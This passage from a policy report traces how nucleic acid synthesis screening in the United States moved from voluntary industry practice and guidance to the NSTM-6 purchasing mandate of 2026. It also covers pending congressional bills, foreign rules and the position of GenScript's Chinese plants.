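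EBRC's 2025 recommendations are similar. They call for an organisation that both companies and governments trust to run the assessments, and for separate comparisons to show where providers disagree about the same sequence. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, published in December 2025, proposes that industry lead the writing of standards that others could enforce, with regulators taking part. It starts from the premise that there is still no agreed way to verify that a provider screens well.

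A clear standard could also save money. Nearly all the providers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest cost of screening was uncertainty about what counted as good enough. Companies did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists did not know which orders a provider would question or what documents it would ask for.

Certification cannot help a company that cannot afford screening, and free software is meant to fill that gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began work with the World Economic Forum in 2020 on a shared screening tool called the Common Mechanism. Another free system, SecureDNA, is designed to automate screening so fully that most providers would not need human reviewers. The large provider that had stayed out of the IGSC because of the expense told Williams and Kane that it was interested in the Common Mechanism,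 which suggests that cost was a real obstacle.

Even with free software, most companies still pay for human review. Hovde and colleagues suggest that the government give screeners a list of institutions registered to work with Select Agents, so that known laboratories could skip some of the checks. DiEuliis and colleagues propose a government grant to the IGSC to subsidize screening or make membership less of a burden.

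Shared tools also raise a problem of trust. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that an ordered sequence can be valuable intellectual property, and that providers usually promise customers not to share it with third parties. Many providers therefore prefer to screen orders in-house. To address this concern, SecureDNA encrypts the orders it checks.

None of these measures would affect a company that could afford to screen but chose not to. Williams and Kane supported the free tools and believed the industry had good motives, but they concluded that the government should stop relying on companies' goodwill and require screening by law.

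## How governments moved from voluntary to required screening

When Terrill testified for the IGSC in September 2010, the consortium was asking the United States government for an official database of dangerous sequences and public money for better screening software. It also wanted people who spent public money on synthetic DNA to buy only from companies with verified screening.

The purchasing rule was an unusual request from an industry group that had promised to govern itself less than a year earlier. It suited the members, who already paid for screening and stood to gain customers from companies that did not. But it would also have put pressure on companies that the consortium had no authority over. In 2006, four years before the request, a federal biosecurity advisory board had recommended tying research funding to the use of compliant suppliers, as Epstein and colleagues recount. The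 United States did not adopt such a rule with outside verification until November 2026.

### Voluntary guidance, 2010 to 2023

Officials had leaned towards voluntary guidance before the IGSC existed. A working group of federal agencies, formed in 2007, reasoned that guidance would be easier to update than a law and would not need a new regulator. The health department published the final guidance in October 2010, a month after Terrill's testimony. Berman calls it the first screening guidance from any national government. The department turned down the request for a database, and the guidance was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants.

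Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcomed the guidance, writing that it would cost little, could start at once and would be easy for other countries to adopt, and that the government should resist calls for anything stricter. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, gave this view some support by finding that voluntary compliance was pervasive. But the report also found that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers, so a condition on their purchases would give companies a strong reason to comply.

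Epstein and colleagues describe two attempts by states to go further. In 2021 Gronvall testified in favour of a Maryland bill that would have required providers to obtain certification, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for operating without it. The bill would also have limited buyers with state funding to certified providers. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, objected that this was a matter for federal regulation and that state laws would form a patchwork. The bill never reached a floor vote. In 2022 California passed a milder law, which requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance so that its campuses buy from providers with safeguards. The law, a weak version of the consortium's purchasing rule, also directs the universities to consider adopting the IGSC's screening criteria.

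The health department's 2023 revision was still voluntary, but it was much broader than the original. It covered RNA and single-stranded DNA, and addressed buyers, resellers and equipment makers as well as providers. The notice in the Federal Register (2023) cited the spread of benchtop synthesizers as one reason for the change. These machines make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no provider sees an order. The department asked manufacturers to build screening into the equipment, and to sell machines capable of making sequences of concern only to customers with a proven legitimate use. Several commenters on the draft had warned that a manufacturer would need to track each machine throughout its life, and that the draft did not explain how.

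### From guidance to a condition of funding

The first federal screening requirement came from an order on artificial intelligence. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which treated the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) followed it in April 2024 with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The announcement presented the framework as a way to "manage the risks of AI" while keeping AI's benefits for biology.

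From 26 April 2025, the framework would require federally funded life scientists to buy from providers that followed its rules. This met most of the IGSC's purchasing request, but not the verification it had asked for, because providers only had to declare that they complied. Executive Order 14110 had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests. Neither agency had done so when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

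The framework survived the rescission, though its standing was doubtful. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework was due to take effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for stronger enforcement. It also aimed to extend screening to research without federal money. An estimated quarter of human pathogen research in the United States falls into that category, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

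The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's official page, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the rules and that an update would follow, but the update took another 15 months.

### How NSTM-6 works

The White House issued NSTM-6 on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, states that the health department and the Department of Agriculture will maintain a public list of these suppliers.

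Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene from a supplier on the list. The supplier verifies the customer and, if the order is at least 50 nucleotides long, passes the sequence to a screener that NIST has verified. If the screener flags the sequence, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern it cannot resolve, and it keeps its records for at least eight years.

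NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers, with testers acting as adversaries. The consortium has thus been granted, in principle, the official database it requested 16 years earlier, along with an algorithm.

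Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that without proven ways to test screening tools, a mandate could become a paperwork exercise with little security value. They are fairly optimistic that NIST can provide those tests, because it has spent several years developing benchmarks and the results so far are encouraging.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers but not their use. NSTM-6 requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

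A funded institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on coverage in the journal Science, reports that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. They will be fully in force in October 2027.

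### NSTM-6 beside the IGSC protocol

Much of the daily work will be familiar to a company that already follows the consortium's rules.

| | IGSC protocol | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Members, by their own promise | Suppliers that want federally funded customers |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 base pairs, falling to 50 by 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Customer checks | Yes | Yes |
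| Suspicious orders | Founders reserved the right to notify authorities | Duty to report |
| Records | At least eight years | At least eight years |
| Outside testing | A test on entry | NIST tests screeners and suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Written for orders that members make and ship | Machine must refuse unauthorized jobs |
| Penalties | No formal penalty | Buyer can lose federal funding for up to five years |

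On record keeping, the government came back to the industry's figure after asking for only three years in 2023 and 2024.

The larger change is that a company's own assurance that it screens orders is no longer enough. The IGSC asked for verified screening in 2010 but never required its own members to take a second test. NSTM-6 also puts the heaviest penalties on the buyer. Tucker had hoped that big customers would insist on screening to protect themselves, and a university that could lose its grants over one careless purchase now has a much stronger reason to insist.

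Governments have done least to meet the consortium's request for public money. The free screening tools came from MIT and NTI. In the 2020 consultation, respondents were still asking the health department to help pay for expertise, for example by paying to train more reviewers. Mehta and Hopkins now propose tax incentives for American companies that offer screening as a service. Even NIST's new duties under NSTM-6 are "subject to the availability of funding".

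### Who falls outside the policy

NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although Executive Order 14292 was meant to cover them. It calls for agencies to apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. A supplier with both covered and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to take on the expense. The policy is also easier to undo than a law because a later administration can revise it.

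The scientists who spoke to *Science* were mostly pleased but had reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had too little time and no guaranteed funding for all it had to do. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers, and expected it to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers.

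Gronvall, who had opposed stricter oversight in 2010, now wanted more than the policy offered. The policy applies only within the United States, and its rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. Its suggestion that manufacturers buy back or replace old machines is not binding. But Gronvall regarded screening as one of many tools and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

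### The bills in Congress

Two bills would extend required screening to orders from private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) from the bill tracker PolicySoup.

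NTI, which campaigns for a screening law, wants the sponsors to combine the two. Its preferred bill would cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, regardless of the customer. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress.

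Between the two introductions, the heads of several AI companies joined the campaign. An open letter of 3 June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record keeping, as the trade magazine GEN reported in *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organizers, gives this list in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

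The signatories asked Congress to act "this session" because the technology is changing quickly. They wanted one national standard instead of a patchwork of conflicting laws, an objection that had also helped to defeat the Maryland bill. They also argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that someone can trace their orders. The subject particularly appeals to AI companies because an AI model can help design a sequence, but someone still has to make the DNA. The law they wanted would mainly burden another industry, so the signatures of DNA manufacturers give the letter more weight than the AI companies' signatures alone would have done.

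Twist and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, have both endorsed screening bills. Mehta and Hopkins say that the industry broadly supports a legal requirement, but that the details matter. For the second point, they cite confidential conversations with leaders of the IGSC and another industry body, which are not a public endorsement of either bill. Neither they nor NTI name GenScript as a supporter or an opponent, so its view of the bills is unclear. The best indication is that GenScript, a founding member of the IGSC, belonged to the group when it asked for a purchasing rule in 2010.

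A law could also give the largest companies an advantage over smaller ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big providers can afford compliance more easily and might shape the rules to suit themselves. Small firms had a similar fear about the IGSC in 2009. Mehta and Hopkins think public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce this risk, because a small provider could then buy screening instead of building its own system.

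### Rules abroad and GenScript's Chinese plants

The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024 for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA there. Under the guidance, providers should verify the customer on every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. It is voluntary, like the American guidance of 2010 and 2023.

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 is much stronger. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit providers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also require screening, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

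These efforts cover a small part of the world. Zakaria and colleagues cite a global map of more than 700 known providers, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without publicising it.

China is the largest market without a national policy on synthesis screening, according to Mehta and Hopkins. The main screening commitment at GenScript's plants in Nanjing and Zhenjiang is therefore still the one the company made through the IGSC. The same is true of other Chinese members, such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech.

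American purchasing rules can nevertheless affect those plants. Buyers in the United States make roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and a foreign provider must meet the American standard to sell to federally funded laboratories. To keep these customers after October 2027, GenScript will need to qualify as an Adherent Supplier, even for genes it makes in China. NSTM-6 can therefore affect screening in Nanjing, as the IGSC's promise does, but under NSTM-6 a government agency checks the result.

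### The House committee's letter

GenScript's links to China have also brought it political scrutiny that has little to do with screening. In mid-2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued its letter about the company. Such a letter is not a legal finding. Shao replied publicly on 10 July that GenScript wanted to "clarify the facts" and was committed to operational transparency. Shao also pointed to the company's American origins and offered to support any United States agency that wanted more information.

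Distrust between the two countries can still hinder screening. Mehta and Hopkins note that it may discourage companies and officials from sharing information across the border about suspicious customers. Providers often need such information to recognize repeated attempts to buy. Mehta and Hopkins take the Chinese companies' membership in the IGSC as evidence that the two sides can agree on common standards despite the distrust.

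But that membership does not show who owns or controls GenScript, or who can see its customers' data. The protocol protects the public from dangerous buyers, while these questions concern the seller. Lawmakers could still worry about ownership and data access at a company that screens every order perfectly, and a company could screen badly even if it had no foreign ties. NSTM-6 does not resolve these questions either, since the supplier duties that NTI describes concern screening, reporting and records. Both sets of rules require providers to keep records, which adds to the data they hold.
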